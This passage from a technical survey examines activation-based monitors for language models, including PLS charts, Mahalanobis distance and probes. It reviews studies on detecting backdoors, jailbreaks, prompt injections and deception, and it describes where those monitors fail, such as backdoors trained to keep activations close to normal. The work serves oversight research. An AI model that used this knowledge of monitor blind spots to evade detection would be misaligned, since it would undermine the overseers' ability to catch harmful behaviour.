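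A later version of the CUSUM used turns 1 to 30 as its baseline and did better, detecting 14 of 18 changes for Llama. It also raised alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations, compared with none for GPT-4o-mini, the model Şenol had used to set the limit. A deployed monitor couldn't use this chart, because it would need the correct answers to measure accuracy.

Short conversations explain part of the failure. Suppose accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁, and the monitor averages W turns in each of m conversations. With independent outcomes, the smallest drop it can detect with probability β at a false-alarm rate of α is approximately

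(z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW), where σᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

and z_q is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Starting from 80% accuracy, with 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for 18. Allowing for repeated checks between turns 34 and 100 raises these figures to 38, 15 and 9.

A behaviour score may give more information per turn than a right-or-wrong answer. If the behaviour raised the score by 1.4 standard deviations, as in the worked example, a single check would need only about four turns by the same calculation. This assumes that turns are independent and that the score works as well in long conversations as it did in training, which nobody appears to have tested.

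Pooling six conversations let the CUSUM detect all three kinds of planned change in both Llama and Gemma. Only two pooled streams per model had no change, and one of the four raised an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is essentially unknown. In the pools with a change, all the conversations changed at the same turn, whereas users' conversations would go wrong at different times, if at all. An alarm from the pool would also not show which conversation to read.

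## How well do distance alarms work on language models?

In principle, T² and SPE charts could catch harmful behaviour that nobody thought to label. No published study appears to have tested this with the PLS or principal components of a language model's activations, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest work that uses PLS is Inoue's *P2LD*, which detects hallucinations, or fluent statements with no basis in fact. It takes the differences between successive layers' activations over the tokens of an answer, reduces them with PCA at each layer, and extracts one PLS component per layer. Logistic regression on the component scores then classifies the answer. On question-answering data from two models, the method matched an established probe when both had all the labels, and did better when labels were scarce. This is encouraging for PLS as a probe, but the classification depends on labels,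 whereas T² and SPE measure distance from a reference set.

A student thesis, *Unmasking Hidden Defects in AI with Anomaly Detection in LLM Representation Space*, describes a detector fitted only to activations from truthful answers. Hallucinations appeared as anomalies at particular tokens, especially in the middle and late layers. The detector was most reliable for severe factual errors, and setting its threshold remained an open problem.

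Other studies use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the square root of T² computed over every dimension of the activation instead of a few components. They show how well distance from normal activations reveals misbehaviour, but not how a PLS projection would change the result.

### Models trained to have a second mode

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for cases where a model's internal processing differs from that of trusted cases, without assuming a cause. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had trained these models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. The detector had to recognise the Bob cases without having seen any.

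The trusted reference set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used 12 other names of each kind. So even the correct test cases differed from the reference set, as harmless traffic often does in deployment.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The results depended heavily on the task. For the five arithmetic tasks, the average over all detectors tried was between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models. For the other five, that average ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 on Mistral and from 0.42 to 0.53 on Llama. Some of the low Llama averages are uninformative because the model never learned the faulty rule for those tasks. But it did learn the rule for the city population and sentiment tasks, where the averages were still only 0.49 and 0.53.

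Johnston and colleagues also tried measuring the Mahalanobis distance along only the top principal components, which is the closest they came to T² on a projection, but their main results list only the ordinary version. Changing the statistic may not matter much, though. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with the AUROC of a method based on how isolated each activation is from its neighbours.

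The distance between the two modes explained more of the variation in the detectors' results. The researchers divided the squared distance between the mean Alice and mean Bob activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The science questions were an exception. Over 99% of their correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set, so the test cases may all have moved away from the reference set for a reason unrelated to the faulty rule.

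Unlabelled data from the test environment also helped. One method combined the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test data had the most excess variance. Its AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But Bob cases were common in these data, and a rare behaviour would contribute much less variance.

It is less clear that the detectors responded to the faulty rule itself. When the researchers used only one name of each kind, the Mahalanobis distance usually did better on Mistral, probably because the name was detectable in the activations. On Mistral, the AUROC was 0.828 for questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer and 0.790 for the others, so detection was no easier when the model was supposed to give a wrong answer. The model may have been following the faulty rule internally in both cases, or the detector may have responded to the Bob-like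 names. On modular addition, detection worked well even though Mistral had not properly learned to behave differently.

### Backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses one distance alarm to detect backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A *backdoor* is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A *prompt injection* is an unauthorised instruction planted in material the model reads. The alarm needs 200 clean examples and works in four steps.

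1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's.
2. For each of these differences, divide every entry's deviation from its clean average by its clean standard deviation, and take the length of the resulting vector.
3. Standardise the lengths and combine them in a Mahalanobis distance across the layers, using a shrunken covariance matrix.
4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the 90th percentile for clean examples, which should give a false-positive rate of 10%.

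The second step ignores correlations between entries, so it needs only one variance per entry. The third step covers just 28 to 48 layers. Together they avoid estimating the full covariance of thousands of dimensions from 200 examples.

The tests used Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, each with 14 backdoors. On average, the monitor missed 0.7% of triggered inputs on Gemma, 0.9% on Qwen 7B, 6.8% on Qwen 14B and 9.4% on Llama. The Qwen 14B and Llama averages each include one backdoor that the monitor missed about 77% of the time. Min and colleagues exclude these two backdoors because the models also misbehaved on clean inputs. Without them, the averages fall to 1.3% and 4.2%. For jailbreaks, the monitor detected 92% to 100% of prompts based on the DAN role-play template, 62% to 100% of softer role-play prompts and 65.5% to 99% of prompts with an optimised suffix.

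The false-positive rates were higher than the expected 10%. They averaged 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests and ranged from 13% to 22% for jailbreaks and 13% to 19% for injections. Min and colleagues attribute this to chance variation with only 200 examples. But chance should produce rates below 10% about as often as rates above it, and with 200 independent examples the standard deviation is only about 2 percentage points.

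Reusing the calibration data probably contributes. The procedure leaves each clean example out when it estimates the covariance between layers, but apparently not when it estimates the mean and standard deviation of each entry. With 200 examples and normally distributed entries, the squared length in the second step averages about 2% more for new clean inputs than for the examples used in the fit. If 4,096 entries varied independently, the standard deviation of the squared length would be only 2.2% of its average, so a 2% bias would be large. Real entries are correlated, which makes the bias smaller relative to the usual variation. Setting the threshold on a separate set of clean examples would remove the bias.

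Combining many layers makes the monitor harder to evade. When an attacker trained backdoors on Llama to keep the distance small, the monitor missed at most 16.5% of triggered inputs for two of the three attacks. For the third, it missed 76.5% at the strongest setting. A single-layer version missed between 35% and 98.5%. A PLS monitor that reads only one layer may have the same weakness.

### Distance alarms and labelled probes on the same data

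*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) compared a Mahalanobis distance with a labelled linear probe on six models. The reference data were about 206,000 safe cases per model, 80% of them used for fitting. They included mathematics, code, general instructions, harmless examples from the same collections as the harmful ones, and the model's own refusals of attacks. The harmful cases were requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. All the activations came from the last token of the model's response, so an alarm would come only after the model had finished writing.

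The table shows the share of harmful cases detected at a 5% false-positive rate, averaged over the three categories.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Residual within clusters | Labelled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 26.4% | 35.9% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 45.8% | 68.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 45.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8% | 58.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 42.1% | 71.9% | 94.8% |
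| Gemma 4 26B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 94.2% |

The Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.756 to 0.914, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 for the probe, but AUROC understates the gap. At the 5% setting, the Mahalanobis distance missed more than half of the harmful cases on five of the six models. Chen and colleagues took these figures from the test data without setting a threshold in advance, so a deployed alarm might not meet its 5% target.

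The middle column shows one of their own methods, the closest of the three to SPE. It divides the reference set into clusters, adapts a sparse autoencoder to each one, and measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs a new activation. It did at least as well as the Mahalanobis distance on every model, so residuals can be useful. But an SPE chart uses one linear reconstruction for all traffic, and PLS chooses its components to predict the label rather than reconstruct the activation.

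In jailbreak tests by Min and colleagues, a method trained on labels also did better than their distance alarm. The method, LLMScan, trains a small classifier on labelled examples for each model and type of attack. It had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on three of the four models, and its average lead over the distance alarm was 0.16 on Llama 3 8B and 0.03 on Qwen2.5 14B. However, LLMScan needs 65 to 113 forward passes per prompt, while the distance alarm adds almost no computation to a single pass.

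Labels help only if they match the behaviour being monitored. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements and used it to look for the faulty rule in Mistral. The probe's AUROC was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. Applying a rule such as "Bob's" evidently differs from stating a misconception, though both produce errors. A distance alarm is most useful when an operator has no labels for the behaviour that matters, which the comparisons with well-matched labels do not test.

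### Low-variance or high-variance directions?

If harmful behaviour changes activations mainly in directions that vary little in normal use, a projection onto a few high-variance components will miss the change, which will appear only in the residual. Min and colleagues state that the most informative anomalies occur in low-variance dimensions, which is why they divide each entry by its standard deviation.

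Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, presents evidence for high-variance directions. His detector, LatentBiopsy, takes the last-token activations of 200 harmless instructions from Alpaca and finds their first principal component, c. For a new prompt with activation f, it computes the angle

θ = arccos(f · c / ‖f‖)

and measures how far θ is from the harmless average in either direction.

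He tested six versions of two Qwen models with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. The AUROC for separating harmful AdvBench prompts from other Alpaca prompts was between 0.937 and 0.964. It hardly changed in versions altered to remove the direction responsible for refusals. The paper sets no threshold, but judging by its precision figures, catching 90% of the harmful prompts would mean flagging 7% to 13% of the harmless ones. Using two to four components instead of one reduced the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. In a separate test, keeping only the ten dimensions with the highest variance worked best.

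Min and colleagues studied the difference between two layers and treated each entry as a dimension, whereas Llorente-Saguer analysed the activations themselves. His 200 reference prompts show variation in at most 200 of the 896 or 1,024 possible directions, so his detector could not learn the normal variation in most of the others. The layer-difference method's success does not settle the question either, because its advantage could come from using differences or from combining layers.

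The evidence for high-variance directions is also fragile. The angles of the harmful prompts had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for harmless ones. Llorente-Saguer suggests that the AdvBench prompts may share a sentence template. In a separate study of 12 small models, he removed final punctuation, and the first principal component of harmless prompts had an AUROC of 0.665. That study also scored and pooled the activations differently, so it is not an exact replication, but the drop is large.

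He also reports that harmful prompts lie on opposite sides of the harmless average in the two model families, but this difference may be an artefact, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. For the base models, the mean angles for harmful and harmless prompts were 1.81 and 1.16 radians in one family and 1.36 and 1.82 in the other. Reversing the sign in the second family would change its angles to 1.78 and 1.32, almost the same pattern as in the first.

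An SPE chart includes the low-variance directions but can still miss an anomaly there. In the earlier example, 999 residual directions had a variance of 1 and one had a variance of 1,000. A shift of 30 standard deviations along one of the low-variance directions raised an alarm only about 3% of the time. If the operator first divided each direction by its standard deviation, the same shift would add 900 to a sum with a standard deviation of about 45, so it would almost certainly raise an alarm.

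An operator could therefore chart a scaled residual alongside the ordinary one. The scaled version is more sensitive to small unusual changes, but also to errors in the estimated variances. Its value also depends on the choice of axes. Neither study shows which version would work better on the residuals of a PLS model.

### Unusual or harmful?

A distance alarm can detect harmful behaviour only if the behaviour looks unusual compared with the reference set, but harmless text can look unusual too. In the clearest test of this, Chen and colleagues applied a detector to two kinds of harmless text missing from its reference set. These were HellaSwag (a test of everyday reasoning) and a collection of ordinary requests for help.

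The detector uses sparse autoencoder features to measure the distance from an activation to the nearest of 50 to 200 cluster centres. Its threshold gave a 5% false-positive rate on familiar harmless text.

| Model | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged | Harmful cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% | 0.0% |
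| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% | 0.4% |

On five of the six models, the detector flagged unfamiliar harmless text more often than harmful text. Its detection rates for harmful text are much lower than the 26% to 68% it averaged across the three categories of harm, probably because pooling all the cases gives more weight to the largest category. The test did not include the Mahalanobis distance, which could give different results. Neither kind of harmless text was exotic, so rare languages or file formats could plausibly cause even more false alarms.

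False alarms were also unevenly spread within the familiar text, as they were across tasks in Gao's AgentDojo test. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold flagged no safe cases in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough data, but it flagged more than half of the safe cases in seven others.

Results from Min and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their alarm caught every injected instruction written as ordinary text, even though the instruction was only a harmless change of task. It also caught every piece of malicious code injected into emails, where code looks out of place. When the malicious code appeared among other code, detection fell to 43% on Llama 3 8B and 88% on Qwen2.5 7B but stayed at 100% on Qwen2.5 14B. Thresholds set with general instructions did not work for email or code, so each kind of traffic needed its own reference examples.

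On Llama, the alarm flagged 27% of harmful requests that had no jailbreak wording. This is not far above the 13% to 22% false-positive rates in the jailbreak tests, so the alarm mostly responded to the wording of the jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5 14B it flagged 92%, which suggests that harmful content alone can be enough to trigger it in some models. Testing a matching set of harmless requests with jailbreak wording would help to separate the effect of the wording from that of the content.

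LatentBiopsy perfectly separated AdvBench prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in all six model versions. This shows that alarming words did not trigger the detector, but not how it would treat unfamiliar harmless text, because the XSTest prompts were not unusual by its measure. In the Qwen3.5 models, they looked more normal than the ordinary Alpaca prompts did. Sentence form may also have helped, since XSTest consists mostly of questions and AdvBench of commands, and the detector reads only the last token.

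An alarm for unusual activations is therefore more likely to flag unfamiliar material than harmful behaviour, at least when harm is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful and 5,000 are harmless but of a new kind. At the rates in the table for Llama 3 8B, the detector would flag about 14 harmful requests, 775 of the new harmless ones and 4,745 familiar ones, so about one alarm in 400 would be for a harmful request.

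Attackers can spread a jailbreak over many attempts, so *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes comparing the activations of many prompts at once with an attack-free reference. This would not remove the ambiguity, because a new group of harmless users could also make a batch differ from the reference, as with the charts of all traffic.

A few labels help much more. Chen and colleagues found that harmful cases and unfamiliar harmless text were concentrated in different clusters, so they used labelled examples to rescale the distance within each cluster. Labelling 1% of each group (about 3,100 harmful and 540 unfamiliar harmless cases) raised the AUROC from 0.265–0.750 to 0.962–0.986, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless text. Even about ten examples of each kind raised the AUROC to at least 0.73 on every model. A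 probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.953–0.981 in the same comparison, so a distance alarm may add little once an operator has thousands of labels, at least for the kinds of harm those labels cover.

For a PLS monitor, this suggests using T² and SPE alarms to choose cases for labelling. Reviewers can add the harmless cases to the reference data and the harmful ones to the positive examples. The operator can then refit the components and set new limits. The limits should still come from a random sample of harmless traffic, because cases chosen for being unusual would push them too high.

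## Where do the linear assumptions fail?

A PLS monitor with T² and residual charts relies on three assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

- *Straight directions.* The behaviour changes activations along a few fixed directions, so a weighted sum of an activation's entries can predict it.
- *One ellipsoid.* Normal activations form a single cloud, so distance from its centre measures how unusual an activation is.
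- *Causal role.* A direction that predicts the behaviour also helps to produce it.

The behaviour score assumes that the behaviour varies along straight directions in activation space, and the T² chart assumes that normal activations form a single ellipsoid. Whether those directions cause the behaviour matters only if the operator wants to explain or change it.

### Straight directions

Linear probes are based on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 statement of it. A strong version covers every feature a network uses, and a weak version covers only some. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place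 the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample isn't one of the features it covers.

Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. The hypothesis then holds if some linear function of the activation predicts the feature with an average error below a chosen tolerance. An operator who tests a PLS monitor on held-out examples is testing a claim of this kind, and doesn't need the general hypothesis to be true.

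PLS can sometimes handle a circular feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) points out that such features lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, though not along one direction, so two components can cover the plane of the circle. Whether a linear score then works depends on the label. If the seven days are evenly spaced in order around a circle, a straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the rest because they are neighbours, but no straight line can separate Tuesday and Friday from the rest.

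In other cases PLS finds nothing. One example has four equally common points, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a label equal to the product of the two coordinates. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the negative examples (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so neither coordinate covaries with the label and there is no first component to extract. In a finite sample the covariance would not be exactly zero, but the direction PLS returned would reflect only noise. Other linear probes would do no better, because every weighted sum of the two coordinates has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

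Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature makes the covariances with the label (0, 0, 1), and a single component then reproduces every label.

Deception could depend on an interaction between two coordinates of the activations. Suppose one encodes whether the model asserts or denies a claim, and the other whether it represents the claim as true or false. A lie is a mismatch between the two, which depends on their product. A linear probe could detect lies only if the model also computed the mismatch as a separate feature.

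The accuracy of a linear probe can depend heavily on which features the network has computed. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear probes to its activations. Probes for a piece's colour were only 62% to 75% accurate, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A piece's colour is the product of its ownership and the colour to move, as in the four-point example. An operator with a poor linear probe should therefore consider redefining the label before trying a more complex probe.

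Even if a model stores a feature as a direction, a linear probe may not read it accurately. For example, if three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart, the dot product for one feature is 1 when it is active alone but 0.5 when a second is active too. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear representation and linear access as separate properties, and proves that non-linear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding. It also shows that the number of features a model can store for linear reading may still grow exponentially with its number of neurons, so overlapping directions alone don't rule out linear monitors.

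### One behaviour, several directions

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset consists of factual questions with system prompts that ask for honest or false answers. Linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on every model, and a small neural network improved on them by at most 0.001.

Kumar nevertheless concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction, since a probe restricted to the first principal component had an AUROC of only 0.609 to 0.804, while one with 50 components reached at least 0.994. This doesn't follow, because the 50-component linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, and the first principal component is found without using the labels. The comparison shows only that the probe's direction isn't the one with the most variance.

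The transfer tests are better evidence that detecting different kinds of deception requires different directions. Kumar fitted probes to instructed lies, to deceptive role-play and to MASK, a benchmark of answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. The table shows the probes' AUROCs on the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Fitted to | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
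|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe detects its own kind of deception almost perfectly but is mostly useless on the others. An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones. Using the best layer for the target data didn't improve transfer on average.

Despite these failures, a linear monitor could still cover all three kinds of deception. If one kind moves activations along one direction and another moves them along a perpendicular direction, the sum of the two directions can detect both. A PLS model fitted to all three datasets together might find such a combination, but it might not work on a fourth.

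The training data caused a failure in Kumar's style tests that looked like a limit of linear probes. The probes on the largest model fell to chance on unfamiliar styles such as slang and pirate speech. After they were refitted with examples of four styles, their average AUROC on four other styles was 0.983.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted the directions that predict deception by repeatedly fitting a linear probe and removing its direction from the activations. They found about 20 in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. These results suggest that a monitor with a few PLS components leaves a lot of information about the behaviour in the residual. The directions need not each be a distinct part of deception, since correlated features can each predict the same label.

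### One ellipsoid

Suppose harmless activations form two equal clusters along one component, perhaps because the conversations are in two languages. The clusters are centred at −5 and +5 with a variance of 1 each, so the pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 1 + 5² = 26. An activation at 0 therefore has a T² of 0, the most normal value possible, although it is five standard deviations from the centre of each cluster. Only about 3 in 100,000 harmless activations would fall between −1 and +1.

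The chart also misses activations well outside the two clusters. The textbook 1% limit on T² for one component is 6.63, so the chart flags an activation only beyond ±13.1, which is eight standard deviations past the centre of the nearer cluster. Setting the limit from held-out examples would lower it to about 2.1 and move the boundary in to ±7.3. The chart would still miss the activation at 0, because no limit on T² can flag that point without flagging almost everything else. Empirical limits can correct for heavy tails, but not for a statistic that misranks how unusual activations are.

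There are three common remedies.

*Separate charts* give each cluster its own mean, covariance and limit. The operator can define the clusters by a known property such as language, or find them with a clustering algorithm. Each new activation is scored against the nearest cluster, so the activation at 0 now has a T² of 25, far above the limit of 6.63. This requires more reference data. With ten clusters, certifying a 1% false-positive rate in each with 95% confidence takes at least 2,990 independent examples instead of 299.

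A *mixture model* describes the reference data as a weighted sum of normal distributions,

p(x) = Σ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where πⱼ is the share of cluster j. The chart plots −log p(x), which is 1.6 at the centre of either cluster and 13.4 at 0, with a 1% limit of about 4.9. Mixtures can treat small groups badly, however. If one of the two clusters held only 1% of traffic, a single 1% limit on −log p(x) would flag about three quarters of that cluster and only 0.2% of the other. The density is low there simply because the group is small. Distances to the nearest cluster avoid this problem because they don't depend on the group's size.

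*Local distances* compare an activation with its nearest neighbours in the reference set, such as the tenth nearest. They need no assumption about the number or shape of the clusters, but the operator must store the reference activations and search them for every new case. Neighbours also become less informative in high dimensions, which is a reason to measure the distances between component scores. In practice, local distances may improve only slightly on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. On Johnston and colleagues' modified models, the results of a local method closely tracked those of the Mahalanobis distance.

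None of these methods can tell whether an activation between two clusters is harmful. A conversation that mixes two languages could land there too.

### Predicting, steering and removing

Researchers can test a direction w of length 1 in three ways, which support different claims.

| Test | Operation on activation x | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compute w · x | The score predicts the behaviour |
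| Steering | Replace x with x + αw | A large enough push along w changes the behaviour |
| Removal | Replace x with x − (w · x)w | The behaviour depended on the part of x along w |

Lee and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse the claim that a model forms a representation with the claim that the model uses it. A probe supports only the first claim. One theory unifies detection and steering, but it applies only to the last layer, while monitors usually read a middle layer.

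In the birth-year experiments described earlier, moving activations along PLS directions changed the models' answers, so the directions passed the steering test. Removal is a harder test, and in small experiments on refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), some directions that detected and steered the behaviour didn't suppress it when removed. The outcome depended on the model, the behaviour and the method used to fit the direction.

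For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations (x₁, x₂) and refuses a request whenever x₁ is positive. x₂ measures how formal the request is, which has no effect on refusal. In the training data, x₁ is 1 for refused requests and −1 for the others. The refused requests also happen to be more formal, so x₂ averages 3 for them and −3 for the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The first PLS direction is the normalized difference between the class means, (1, 3)/√10.

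This direction detects refusals almost perfectly on similar data, and it can also steer them. The model refuses a request at (1, 0). Subtracting 4w from that activation lowers x₁ to −0.26, and the model stops refusing. But removing the direction from the same activation leaves (0.9, −0.3), and the model still refuses. The direction mostly measures formality, so removing it barely changes x₁.

If removing a direction doesn't change the output, the model may still have used that direction. Other directions may carry the same information, as Boxo and colleagues' results suggest, or later layers may restore what the researcher removed. Successful steering is also ambiguous, because a large push can move an activation far outside its normal range and change the output for reasons unrelated to what the direction represents.

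An alarm can rely on a feature that predicts harmful requests even if the model doesn't use that feature, just as a barometer helps to forecast storms without causing them. The operator needs to know the detection and false-positive rates on the relevant traffic, which a causal test doesn't measure. However, a feature that is only correlated with harmful requests can stop working when the traffic changes. For example, a monitor that relies on formality would stop working if informal users began to make requests that the model refuses.

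In 29% to 41% of Kumar's examples with a deceptive system prompt, the model answered correctly despite the instruction, so it may not have lied. The probes detected both these cases and the confirmed lies with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on the two models compared. They may therefore be detecting the instruction to deceive, or an intention to follow it, rather than a false statement. Detecting either could be useful in an alarm, but the score wouldn't prove that the model lied.

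### Kernel PLS

Kernel PLS extends the method to curved relationships. In ordinary PLS, the first direction is proportional to Xᵀy, so the first component scores are proportional to XXᵀy. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of training examples. Rosipal and Trejo (2001), in *Kernel Partial Least Squares Regression in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, replace it with a matrix K whose entries are

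Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The *kernel* k measures the similarity of two examples as the dot product of their transformed versions. The algorithm can therefore fit a linear model to the transformed data without computing the transformation.

For the four points with product labels, the kernel k(x, z) = (x · z)² equals 4 for two points in the same class and 0 for two points in different classes. Multiplying the centred kernel matrix K by the label vector y gives 8y, so the first component separates the classes perfectly.

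A common general-purpose choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / 2σ²).

The operator has to choose the width σ. If σ is very small, each example resembles only itself and the model can memorise the labels. *Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent* proves that, with a sufficiently flexible kernel and a suitable rule for when to stop adding components, the error approaches its lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. The theorem doesn't guarantee good results from a few hundred labels.

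On the datasets Rosipal and Trejo tested, kernel PLS matched regression on kernel principal components while using significantly fewer components. Rosipal's *Kernel Partial Least Squares for Nonlinear Regression and Discrimination* extended the method to two-class labels, the usual case for a behaviour monitor. No published work appears to test kernel PLS on a language model's activations.

Kernel PLS has a serious drawback in the computation it requires. *KF-PLS* (2023) describes scoring new data by computing the kernel between each new example and the training examples. With 10,000 training activations of 4,096 entries, this takes about 41 million multiplications for each new activation, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe. The operator must also store all the training activations. *Lanczos Approximations for the Speedup of Kernel Partial Least Squares Regression* (Krämer, Sugiyama and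 Braun, 2009) notes that the time needed to fit the model grows with the square of the number of examples. Its approximation reduces the time needed to compute error bars from cubic to quadratic.

Kernels can also extend T² and residual charts, but they need careful tuning. In the simulated chemical plant, Duma and colleagues could not detect the step change in feed temperature using linear charts or a kernel with one width for all 52 variables. They detected it after fitting a separate width for each variable. The tuning took at most four minutes on a laptop, but it required data from faulty operation, which they consider the method's main limitation. Charts tuned on two faults also detected two related ones, although less clearly in the harder case.

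Separate widths make sense for sensors because each sensor measures a specific quantity. The entries of an activation depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, so with separate widths, rotating the axes would change the result. An operator would also have to fit thousands of widths, which would require examples of the behaviour.

### Truncated polynomial classifiers

A *truncated polynomial classifier* adds products of activation entries to a linear probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, used polynomials of up to the fifth order. A full second-order term alone would need about 14 million distinct weights for an activation with 5,376 entries. They therefore restricted each term to 64 directions, which gives the score

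s = w₀ + w · x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · x)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For the four points with product labels, two squares are enough, because x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The linear probe was fitted first and its weights were frozen, and then higher polynomial orders were added one at a time. The operator can therefore stop after any order and still have a working classifier. In a cascade, the monitor computes the higher orders only if the estimated probability of harm is still uncertain. With suitable settings, the cascade often matched the full polynomial's performance while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

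The main test used WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial, with about 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. Each classifier's input was the average activation over the prompt's tokens. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five training runs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct, shown here as a percentage.

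| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Fifth-order polynomial | Polynomial's gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

In this comparison, the polynomial probe beat the linear probe on all four models, but by no more than 1.4 points. On Llama, a simpler probe using only second-order terms scored slightly higher than the polynomial probe, at 84.78.

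The difference between validation and test data mattered much more. On held-out prompts from the training collection, all the methods scored between 95 and 99. Their scores fell by about 9 to 13 points on the official test set. On Qwen, the polynomial's lead over the linear probe shrank from 1.85 points to 0.04. Better training data might therefore help more than a more flexible classifier.

The gain was larger than average in some categories. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about social stereotypes and discrimination. It also transferred better to ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, raising F1 from 46.3 to 57.7. The detection rate rose from 78.7% to 82.2% while the false-positive rate fell from 12.5% to 8.0%, so the gain wasn't just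 a different trade-off between the two. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, F1 rose by only 2.8 points, and both classifiers flagged about a third of harmless texts.

These comparisons used a fixed probability threshold of 0.5 and don't show how well detection works at a strict false-positive rate such as 1%. An operator with a stricter threshold would also have to adapt the cascade so that it applies the extra computation to inputs that score near that threshold instead of near 0.5.

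Polynomials are easier to inspect than neural networks because the second-order term splits into contributions from pairs of activation entries, but these contributions are hard to use as explanations in practice. When the second-order classifier gave a score of 18.11 to a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the largest contributions from individual pairs were only about 0.005. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs have no obvious meaning to people, and suggest applying the polynomial to sparse autoencoder features instead.

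### When is a linear monitor enough?

The gain from non-linear probes is often small. It was close to zero for Kumar's instructed lies, and the fifth-order polynomial gained at most 1.4 points of F1 in the main WildGuardMix comparison. A neural network also barely improved Carmichael's weak linear predictions of token loss, so a poor linear result doesn't imply that a non-linear probe will do better.

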